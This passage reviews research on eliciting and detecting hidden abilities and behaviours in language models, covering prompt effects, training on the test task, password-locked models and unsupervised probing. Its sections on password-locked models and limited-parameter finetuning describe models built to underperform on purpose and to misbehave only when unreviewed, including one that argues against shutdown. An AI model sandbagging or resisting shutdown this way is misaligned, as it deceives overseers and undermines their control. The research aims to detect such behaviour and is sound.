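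Examples in a prompt can also affect the quality of a model's answers. Barnes and her colleagues gave Codex three solved programming problems before each new one. Codex wrote worse code when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code regardless of the examples helped only a little. Codex could evidently write better code than it did after the buggy examples. The researchers thought the unfamiliarity of the buggy prompts was unlikely to matter much, because the training data contained plenty of poor code. Codex also did better with correct examples than with none. Three short solutions can hardly teach programming, so most of that improvement probably came from eliciting ability the model already had.

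But examples can also teach the model the material being tested. Four French words with their translations show it what the task is, while forty thousand would give it much of the vocabulary it is being tested on. For numbers in between, it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from information in the examples. As with the bracket prompt, a tester can avoid this problem by using unrelated examples. For three-digit addition, these could be questions about dates, which also have short numerical answers.

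### What is a fair prompt?

The same problem arises in comparisons between models and people. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) adapts animal experiments into tests for artificial agents. It borrows the principle from comparative psychology that a researcher interpreting a result has to consider the participant's previous training, familiarity with the set-up, evolution and development.

Earlier work had suggested that people handle nested sentences more reliably than language models do. An example is "The teachers that the student near the windows admires are tired", in which "are" has to agree with "teachers" despite the nouns in between. Lampinen (2022) noted that only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, they did better than the people had. The prompt may have taught the models something about nested sentences, but the training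 may have done the same for the people.

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* takes the opposite approach to making the comparison fair, by removing the humans' preparation. Each participant answered only one test question, and the screening questions came afterwards so that they couldn't serve as practice. Models trained to follow instructions largely matched the humans when both had examples, but did worse when neither did. The paper agrees with Lampinen that giving examples is probably the more productive way to probe a model's competence, although it makes the experiment less controlled. It also warns against ignoring the results without examples, because several studies have found models insensitive to the instructions in their prompts.

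Other researchers leave out examples on principle. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) tested knowledge that models gain in training, so it gave them no examples that would let them adapt to the task within the prompt. The models received almost the same instructions as the human participants. The main change was to replace a request to answer quickly with a list of the answer options.

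Giving people and models the same instructions doesn't prepare them equally, though. Adults have answered multiple-choice questions since school, while GPT-2, one of the models in the study, had no training in following instructions. If GPT-2 fails, it may not understand implied meaning, or it may just be unused to the format. A test without examples shows how a model will respond when a user asks it something, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can't do.

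### Models that have practised for the test

Even when every model gets the same prompt, some have trained more on the task than others. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from test questions leaking into the training data. A model can train on the test task, for example on thousands of other multiple-choice questions, without training on any question from the test.

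The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo included instructions with answers in their models' original training data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training texts partly by comparing how models trained on different mixes did on benchmarks, the standard tests of language models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. The method ranks training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, and uses the classifier to filter the whole collection.

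Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard any of this as cheating, but they wanted to measure its effect. They tested 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, none of them tuned for chat, on two benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems with several steps. They modelled a model's accuracy $A$ as

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

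$C$ is the amount of computation used in the original training, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $c_e$ marks the point below which models do no better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. So $\theta$ is the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

The lead was more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then changed the format of three benchmarks, including ARC, which consists of science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. In the cloze format, the prompt doesn't list the four options, and the model's answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question.

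| Benchmark | Format | Lead of newer models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | More than 7 points |
| MMLU | Cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Multiple choice | Large, roughly as on MMLU |

The newer models were ahead only when they had to choose from a list. The questions were the same in both formats, so if the newer models had memorised leaked answers or knew more, they should have been ahead in the cloze format too. Their lead on MMLU therefore seems to come mostly from being better at multiple choice.

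### The same training for everyone

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. They compare this to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for multiple choice, and on about 600,000 problems, or 200 million tokens, for mathematics. The newer models then lost their lead on both the multiple-choice and the mathematics benchmark, because the older models gained much more from the training, often starting from chance.

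The researchers tested this explanation by creating the advantage themselves. They fine-tuned some older models on the task data and compared them with the same models without the fine-tuning. The difference resembled the one between new and old models, and it disappeared when both groups received further training.

Models also changed rank, by an average of 7.7 places and up to 21 on GSM8K, and by an average of 4.8 and up to 16 on MMLU. Before the training, every Pythia model scored at chance and the Qwen 1.5 models looked far superior. Afterwards, the two families and Llama 2 followed much the same trend. The training also lowered the model size at which ability seems to appear. Without it, older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about the scale of Pythia-6.9B, but after 64,000 training examples they did so at about the scale of Pythia-410M.

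*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models. Without the training, benchmarks for similar skills often ranked the models differently. The training made the rankings agree far more. Zhang and colleagues report that it also made the table of scores essentially rank one, which means that one number for each model and one for each benchmark nearly determine every score. They recommend making such training a standard part of testing.

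### A fair comparison with an unknown starting point

Suppose one model scores 25% on a test with four options per question and another scores 60%, but after the same training both score 62%. The first model may have known the subject all along and needed only to learn the format, or it may have learned the subject from the training. We can't tell which from its final score. Equal training removes an unfair advantage from the comparison, but it is also a very strong probe, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence of what a model knew beforehand.

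The training questions for MMLU came from other tests and can't have supplied most of the facts it covers, so an older model whose score rose from chance after training must have had much of the knowledge already. The cloze results, which involved no training, support this. GSM8K is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model the skill being tested. The newer models may have acquired that skill in their original training and the older ones in the fine-tuning. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead before fine-tuning reflected a real difference in ability, which the equal training erased. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe newer models as largely equivalent to older ones that have trained on the test task. That can be true even if the training gave both groups a real skill.

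Zhang and colleagues are careful to call what they measure a model's potential. They still recommend testing a model without the training to find out how well it performs as it is.

The choice of training data also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They also criticize the training questions supplied with MMLU for being mostly about reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge. That mismatch may be a defect when ranking models fairly, but it is an advantage when finding out what a model already knew, because reading questions teach the multiple-choice format without giving away the facts. Wang and Heckel's method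 starts from a single labelled example, then trains the model without correct answers.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

To find out how much preparation is too little or too much, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to do well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Without the password, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote code about as badly as Pythia-1B. The researchers then fine-tuned these models without the password and compared the results with the score the models had achieved with it.

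For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is one letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues say this is probably because a long answer gives the model more information than a letter and is harder to memorise. One long program may therefore prepare the model as much as several hundred single-letter answers.

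The strongest evidence of elicitation came from training the model on one kind of task and testing it on another. Demonstrations for one recognisable group of problems also unlocked good performance on other groups. Fine-tuning on one skill could unlock a second skill that the researchers had locked with a different password. The demonstrations contained little or nothing about the second skill, so the model must already have had it.

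Training on demonstrations didn't recover the model's full ability, however many were used, when the demonstrations were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them well. This matters for skills in which a model surpasses people, since nobody could write good demonstrations of them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of showing them, often helped when someone could at least recognise a good answer.

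An ability hidden by fine-tuning may also be easier to recover than one that a model fails to show for other reasons. This is less of a concern because Greenblatt and colleagues found broadly similar results with models that had the password lock from the start of their training. But the password score shows only whether a method has missed an ability. To find out whether the method also teaches the ability, a researcher has to give the same training to a model that lacks it.

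### Limiting how much training can change

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, make that comparison for behaviours. Their method trains a model on blatant examples of some unwanted behaviour, but updates only a random fraction $p$ of the parameters that it could train. The score $e$ is how strongly the model then shows the behaviour on new prompts, as judged by another language model. After $T$ steps, usually 100, they divide this by the score with every parameter free to change:

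$$R = \frac{e(M_{T,p})}{e(M_{T,1})}$$

A value near 1 means the small fraction was enough. The idea is that a model with a hidden tendency needs less change to show it than a model without one.

The researchers first built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehave only when the system prompt suggests that nobody reviews the replies. One flatters the user's bad reasoning, and another argues against being shut down. Each had a control trained to behave well in all circumstances. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart with ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of a bad answer for the model to continue. When they trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, every model with a hidden behaviour learned it faster than its control did.

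When the fraction of parameters was too small, neither model learned anything, and when it was too large, both learned the behaviour. For most behaviours, the gap between the models was widest at 3% to 10%. This is the same trade-off as in the bracket example, and here the control shows which probe strengths are useful.

The controls had trained only on good replies, which might have made them resist the bad examples. A second test reduces this concern because it used ordinary Qwen3-14B as the control for seven models that other researchers built. The training examples were related to the hidden behaviours but did not show the behaviours themselves. For a model that was sceptical of AI legislation, the examples were arguments for releasing powerful AI quickly. The models with hidden behaviours still learned faster, most clearly at 10% to 20% of the parameters. Kane and colleagues selected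 the seven partly because their behaviours were easy to see, so subtler ones may be harder to detect.

The researchers also tested behaviours that nobody had built in. Gemma3-27b-it tends to produce distressed replies after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct don't. Gemma learned to do so openly with 15% to 25% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter, and the other two models needed more. Because Gemma might just learn everything more easily, the researchers also trained it to answer in Greek and to mention birds in nearly every sentence. It needed at least 25% of the parameters for those behaviours, but only 5% to reach a comparable level of distress. The two comparisons are more convincing together, because if Gemma just learned easily, it would have needed few parameters for all three behaviours, and if distress were just easy to learn, all three models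 would have needed few parameters for it.

The evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B includes only the second kind of comparison. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that led the model to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours. These values match the search results, but developers probably train models harder against recommending drugs than against false claims about code. That training may have made the other two behaviours slow to appear, even if the model had some tendency towards them.

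Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and an auditor has to guess the behaviour in advance to write the examples. Kane and colleagues also test tendencies rather than skills. Any chat model can flatter a user, so training only has to change how readily it does so. The right fraction for a skill could be very different. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training a hundred parameters recovered up to half the gain from full fine-tuning. A fraction as large as Kane and colleagues' might teach a model a skill it never had.

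## Can a model be trained for the test without being told the answers?

Kane and colleagues limit how many of a model's parameters training may change. Other researchers leave the correct answers out of the training. A model or probe that never sees a correct answer can't learn the task from its labels, so a good score afterwards is easier to credit to the original model. To guide the training without the answers, researchers have used logical consistency, the model's own predictions and even coin flips.

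### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected that few features of a model's activations besides truth would follow this rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
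2. Store the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply tell the two words apart.
4. Train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true.

For each question, the training minimises

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

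Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option half the time, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

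Burns and colleagues did use the correct answers to make one choice about each probe. The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false, so they scored it both ways and kept the better result. This gives the probe only one bit of information about the answers. On 400 test questions, it would raise the accuracy of pure guessing from 50% to about 52% on average, far too little to explain the results.

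### Finding Alice's opinion instead of the truth

The logic behind CCS is much weaker than it looked, because any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For example, let $h$ be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ is always consistent and confident, so its loss is zero, although it has nothing to do with truth.

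The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, the researchers had the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS had classified the original reviews well, but its accuracy fell to 50% on the altered ones, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

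In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each one. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The review's own sentiment was still visible in the activations but less prominent. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general position, and almost half the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on texts about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

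Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and uses no logic. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, and that CCS assumes the next most prominent is knowledge.

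This matters less when the tester has the answers and can check the probe against them. High accuracy then still shows that something in the activations tracks the answers, even though the probe learned without labels. That something could be a surface cue, such as the number of cheerful words in a review. But Burns and colleagues hoped to use CCS on questions nobody has the answers to, where a tester couldn't tell a truth probe from an Alice probe.

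### Labels that predict one another

A later method uses much more of what the model has learned. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole dataset so that the labels make sense together, and then fine-tune it on those labels. They call the method Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, it looks for the labels with the highest score

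$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label after seeing all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. Without $I(D)$, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

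Suppose two of the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the other two are their opposites. The ban on contradictions still allows labelling honesty and cheating as more harmless, but no single idea of harmlessness predicts both, so that labelling scores badly. Labelling lying and cheating as more harmless is consistent, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". ICM can therefore usually tell true from false, which CCS could not.

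Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM starts by labelling about eight examples at random. It then repeatedly picks another example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on.

The table compares ICM with CCS and with training on labels from the benchmark or from people. The models are Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks.

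| Task | CCS | ICM | Given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer to a tricky question true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

CCS did much worse, even though Wen and colleagues used the test answers to pick its best layer. They also tried a task that people do poorly, telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators got about 60% right, while ICM reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from training on correct labels.

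Then they designed a task on which the method ought to fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. This is a useful control because it shows that the method doesn't give the model the tester's answers. It also shows how the method can miss an ability. A 70-billion-parameter model can surely notice the word "sun" in a poem, but it failed because it had no indication that the sun mattered.

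Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. When they tested the reward models themselves, training on 5,000 human labels worked better on average than ICM for Claude 4 Sonnet. They expected human labels to work better on subjects such as mathematics, because ICM can't go beyond what the model has already learned.

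The model may have memorised some of the test answers. Wen and colleagues think this is unlikely for Llama, partly because the models scored near chance on the tasks before training. But that is weak evidence, because their main result is that a model can know much more than its first answers show, and this could include memorised test answers.

### Rewarding answers at random

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a reward, and training changes the weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. The reward normally depends on whether the answer is correct.

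*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the check with a coin flip and proposes the result as a probe. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0 at random. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, training makes the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely. If all four rewards are the same, they have no effect.

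The coins carry no information about which answers are correct. If the training were run twice with the same random draws, once with a proper answer checker attached and once with a checker that approves only wrong answers, both runs would end with the same weights, because the training never uses the checker's output.

It is less obvious how such training could do anything useful. Each coin flip is as likely to count for an answer as against it, and Mao and colleagues prove that the pushes from the reward cancel out on average. A single run can still move the model a long way, just as a person taking random steps may end up far from home. The possible directions depend on the answers the model writes. If some of those answers use a good method, a lucky run may make that method more common.

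### What reachability measures

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how good a model can become under fixed limits on its training. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting model, $B$ the training budget, $J$ the score on the task, and $\mathfrak{A}$ a list of allowed training procedures. $U$ stands for all the randomness in a run. Then

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\left[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\right]$$

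In words, take the average final score of each allowed procedure over many runs, and then the highest of these averages. For the probe, Mao and colleagues allow only procedures that never use correct answers. Random-reward training is one of them, so its average improvement,

$$\Delta_{\text{rand}} = \mathbb{E}_U\left[J(\mathcal{A}_{\text{rand},B}(\theta_0; U))\right] - J(\theta_0)$$

is a lower bound on how much the model can gain. They connect this with usable information, since training may make the answer easier to get from a question that already determines it.

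Training can teach a model a new skill without using correct answers. For example, a procedure that always wrote the same arithmetic program into the weights wouldn't need an answer checker, but it would make every model look capable of arithmetic. The definition is therefore informative only if the list of allowed procedures is narrow, as when it contains only random-reward training.

### From pre-training to mid-training

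Mao and colleagues ran the probe on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published many checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different points in its training. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on arithmetic word problems generated by a program, and tested it on 200 others. The table gives mean gains in percentage points. Mid-training is a shorter stage that follows pre-training and uses more selective data.

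| Checkpoint | Accuracy at the start | Gain, correct answers rewarded | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

They call the three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). The mid-training data included grade-school maths problems much like the test, so comparing checkpoints from before and after the model began training on such problems is also a rough check on the probe. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pre-training checkpoints ended at 50% or above, but 15 of the 96 runs from later checkpoints did.

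Checkpoints with the same score can differ widely in how much they gain from training. Those at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%. When Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the best of four runs reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one. The averages were about 5% and 31%, so the difference doesn't come only from picking the best run. But these runs used the correct answers, so the later checkpoint may have had more hidden ability or may just have learned faster. Random rewards, which were meant to separate these possibilities, left both checkpoints at an average of 3.0%.

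### The same answers and the same coins

A model that starts out better also writes better answers to learn from. To separate the two advantages, Mao and colleagues took the last checkpoint of pre-training and the first of mid-training and had each write answers to 500 questions. They then trained each model on each set of answers 16 times, with identical random rewards.

| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy at the start | Mean gain | Best final score |
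|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training model | Pre-training model | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training model | Mid-training model | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training model | Pre-training model | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training model | Mid-training model | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training model gained more on average from either set of answers, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend only on the quality of the answers. But the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. With answers from the pre-training model, the mid-training model had the larger gain in only 6 of the 16 pairs. Its mean gain with those answers was 4.5 points, but would have been about 0.4 without the single run that reached 80%. Of the six statistical tests that Mao and colleagues had planned, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-training model's score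 changed more, in either direction.

The scoring program may also pick up the wrong number, because some models answer a question, then invent a new one and answer that too. Mao and colleagues rescored the experiment using only the text before any new question. The pre-training model then started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, ahead of the mid-training model at 14.5%. After training, the pre-training model had dropped to between 21% and 29% on average, and the mid-training model had risen to about 39%.

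The two models still responded differently, but the pre-training model could evidently solve many of the problems all along, so its small gain from random rewards didn't show that it lacked the ability. The two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% might also have differed from the start under such a rule.

### Training on nonsense

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues changed the training prompts and kept the rewards random. They used the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, and always tested it on real problems. Most prompts kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, even when no maths problem followed.

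| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final score | Best final score | Gained over 10 points | Fell to 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Maths problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens after the maths instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

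Training on random tokens with the instruction raised one run's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every score recorded during training stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that the prompt gives the model usable information about the task even when the reward gives none.

That information is mostly harmless by the rule Barnes suggested for prompts, since being told to solve a maths problem wouldn't help a person do the arithmetic. But the method still involves some guidance, even though it uses no correct answers. In the programming tasks that Mao and colleagues also tried, each prompt included one of the tests that the program had to pass.

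The instruction may also matter because the test prompts contained it, so training with it changed how the model responds to prompts that look like the test. Training on bare random tokens changed the weights by a similar amount, but perhaps mostly in ways that affect the model's response to random tokens. Training with an instruction in the same format but about a different task would help separate the two explanations.

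### Average runs and best runs

Mao and colleagues define reachability by the average score, and by that definition the instruction didn't help. With it, the average fell to 17.5%, below the starting point. The average also fell below the starting point at 4 of the 12 mid-training checkpoints when they trained on real problems. Across all twelve, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of about 3.7 points. The 68.5% figure is the best of 32 runs, and finding the best run requires the correct answers.

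Mao and colleagues report every score in their appendix and warn that a best run shows neither typical performance nor a ceiling. They calculate that choosing one of eight runs conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information, but note that this doesn't limit the gain in accuracy, because one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. The count also leaves out earlier choices. They chose their training settings after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs with 34 configurations, and choosing one of 34 would add about five bits.

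Eight bits are still far too few to encode a method for solving word problems. One run reached 89.5% on 200 problems it hadn't trained on, and guessing can't produce that score. Such a run is good evidence that the starting model was already close to solving the problems, even if most runs from the same checkpoint failed. The best run is therefore more informative than the average about whether an ability was present, provided that the same procedure fails on models without the ability. The early pre-training checkpoints give some evidence that it does.

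A failure is much less informative. Eight random-reward runs from the checkpoint at 13 billion tokens of mid-training all ended at or below 20%, while the best runs from the checkpoints at 9 and 21 billion tokens reached 78% and 89.5%. The model is very unlikely to have lost the ability by 13 billion tokens and regained it by 21 billion, and every run that rewarded correct answers from the middle checkpoint reached at least 98.5%.

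### Why do random rewards ever help?

Shao and colleagues reported that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math on mathematics benchmarks, though gains in other model families were less consistent. Mao and colleagues review several explanations.

One explanation is contamination, where the model saw the benchmark and its answers during its original training. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen2.5. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave lasting gains. Yan and colleagues traced some of the gains to middle layers that retrieve memorised answers. Where this explanation holds, training with random rewards reveals memorised answers, which aren't the kind of knowledge a tester is looking for. Contamination can't easily explain the gains on Mao and colleagues' generated problems, although OLMo-2 had already been trained on very similar ones.

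Other explanations concern the training procedure. The usual algorithm clips its updates to discourage large changes in a token's probability in a single step. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. But Mao and colleagues trained two models on the same answers without clipping, and one of those runs still reached 80%. Chen and colleagues argue that an accurate model writes fewer wrong answers for the coins to reward by accident. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the accidental rewards were the same for both models, and the models still differed. However, the experiment didn't test Chen and colleagues' theory under the conditions it assumes, where each model learns from its own answers.

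Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to ability already in the model and to information in the prompt. They concede that the change may be shallow, and that the model may only have learned to produce correct answers more reliably. Part of the change was clearly in how the model presented its answers. The prompts asked for the answer on a separate line after a marker, and when the scoring required that format, all 15 runs that had ended at 50% or above fell below 50%, including the run with 89.5%, which fell to zero.

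## What changes when the probe is itself a language model?

Keeping the correct answers out of a probe's training only helps if the probe didn't already know them. A verbalizer, a language model that turns another model's activations into words, may well know them from its original training. When it reports that the target, the model under study, knows something, it may be drawing on its own knowledge.

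### Putting an activation into another model

The simplest verbalizers, Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no training. Suppose a researcher wants to know what the target has computed by the last token of "the United States". She stores that token's vector at some layer, then gives the verbalizer a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The currency of ? is". She replaces the placeholder's vector with the stored one. The tokens after the placeholder draw on the inserted vector through attention, and the verbalizer completes the sentence.

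This works most easily when the verbalizer is a copy of the target, because both then use the same internal coordinates. If they are different models, the researcher first has to train a map from one model's coordinates to the other's.

Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) inserts the activation vectors of all the input's tokens into the verbalizer and trains it on LatentQA's questions and answers about them. For instance, the activations may come from a conversation in which the assistant was told to be formal, and the question may be about the assistant's tone.

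Verbalizers are the strongest probes covered so far, because their original training probably included the facts in the test. Given the vector for "the United States", a verbalizer can identify the country and use its training to name the dollar as the country's currency, even if the vector contains nothing about currencies.

### The text-only baseline

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (They are not the Li and colleagues who used prompts to probe GPT-2.) They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. A verbalizer conveys nothing privileged if it only repeats information from the input or adds its own knowledge.

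The experiments used six sets of facts from earlier work on verbalizers and two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. Each model verbalized its own activations. For the text-only baseline, the same model got the original input and the question as text, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. The verbalizers' scores are averages over the target's first 15 layers.

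| Facts | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average, Llama | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Average, Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

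Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it. The researchers inserted the vector at each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and gave credit if any of the outputs contained the answer.

LIT beat the text-only baseline by a statistically significant margin on the two athlete tasks with Llama. This may be partly because LatentQA training makes answers short, while an ordinary chat model can reach its 20-token limit before giving the answer.

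We can't tell from these tasks whether LIT used what the target knew, because a model given no activations did just as well on average. LIT may sometimes have read "dollar" directly from the activations.

LIT did need some information from the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations, it scored 0.00 on currencies and no higher than 0.20 on any task. Ministral scored 0.85 on currencies when given the text, so it had learned most of the answers. It presumably couldn't identify the country from Llama's activations.

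### Rebuilding the input from the activations

If verbalizers work by recovering the text and then answering from it, a system that does the two steps separately should do about as well. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that activations nearly always determine the input, but their algorithm needed a copy of the target model to test its guesses. Li and colleagues instead trained an inversion model, which takes activations and generates the text that produced them. They trained it on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, using activations from layer 15 of Llama. Then they gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama, without the activations.

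This two-step system also averaged 0.64 on the six tasks when given the activations of all the input's tokens. It scored within 0.01 of the text-only baseline on each task, so the inversion lost almost none of the information the tasks required.

Rebuilding the text from a single vector was harder. The better of two inversion models, followed by an ordinary Llama, averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had many attempts at each question, and its average fell to about 0.10 when limited to one layer of the target and one layer of the verbalizer. LIT restricted to layer 15 still did better than inversion on both athlete tasks, so Li and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that inversion always wins under such matched conditions.

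### When the two models know different things

A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues created them with PersonaQA, a set of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. Then they gave the target a text that named one of these people and asked the verbalizer about that person's attributes.

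The dataset has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with the names. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, and the third uses invented words for both names and attributes. The table gives scores for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
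| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

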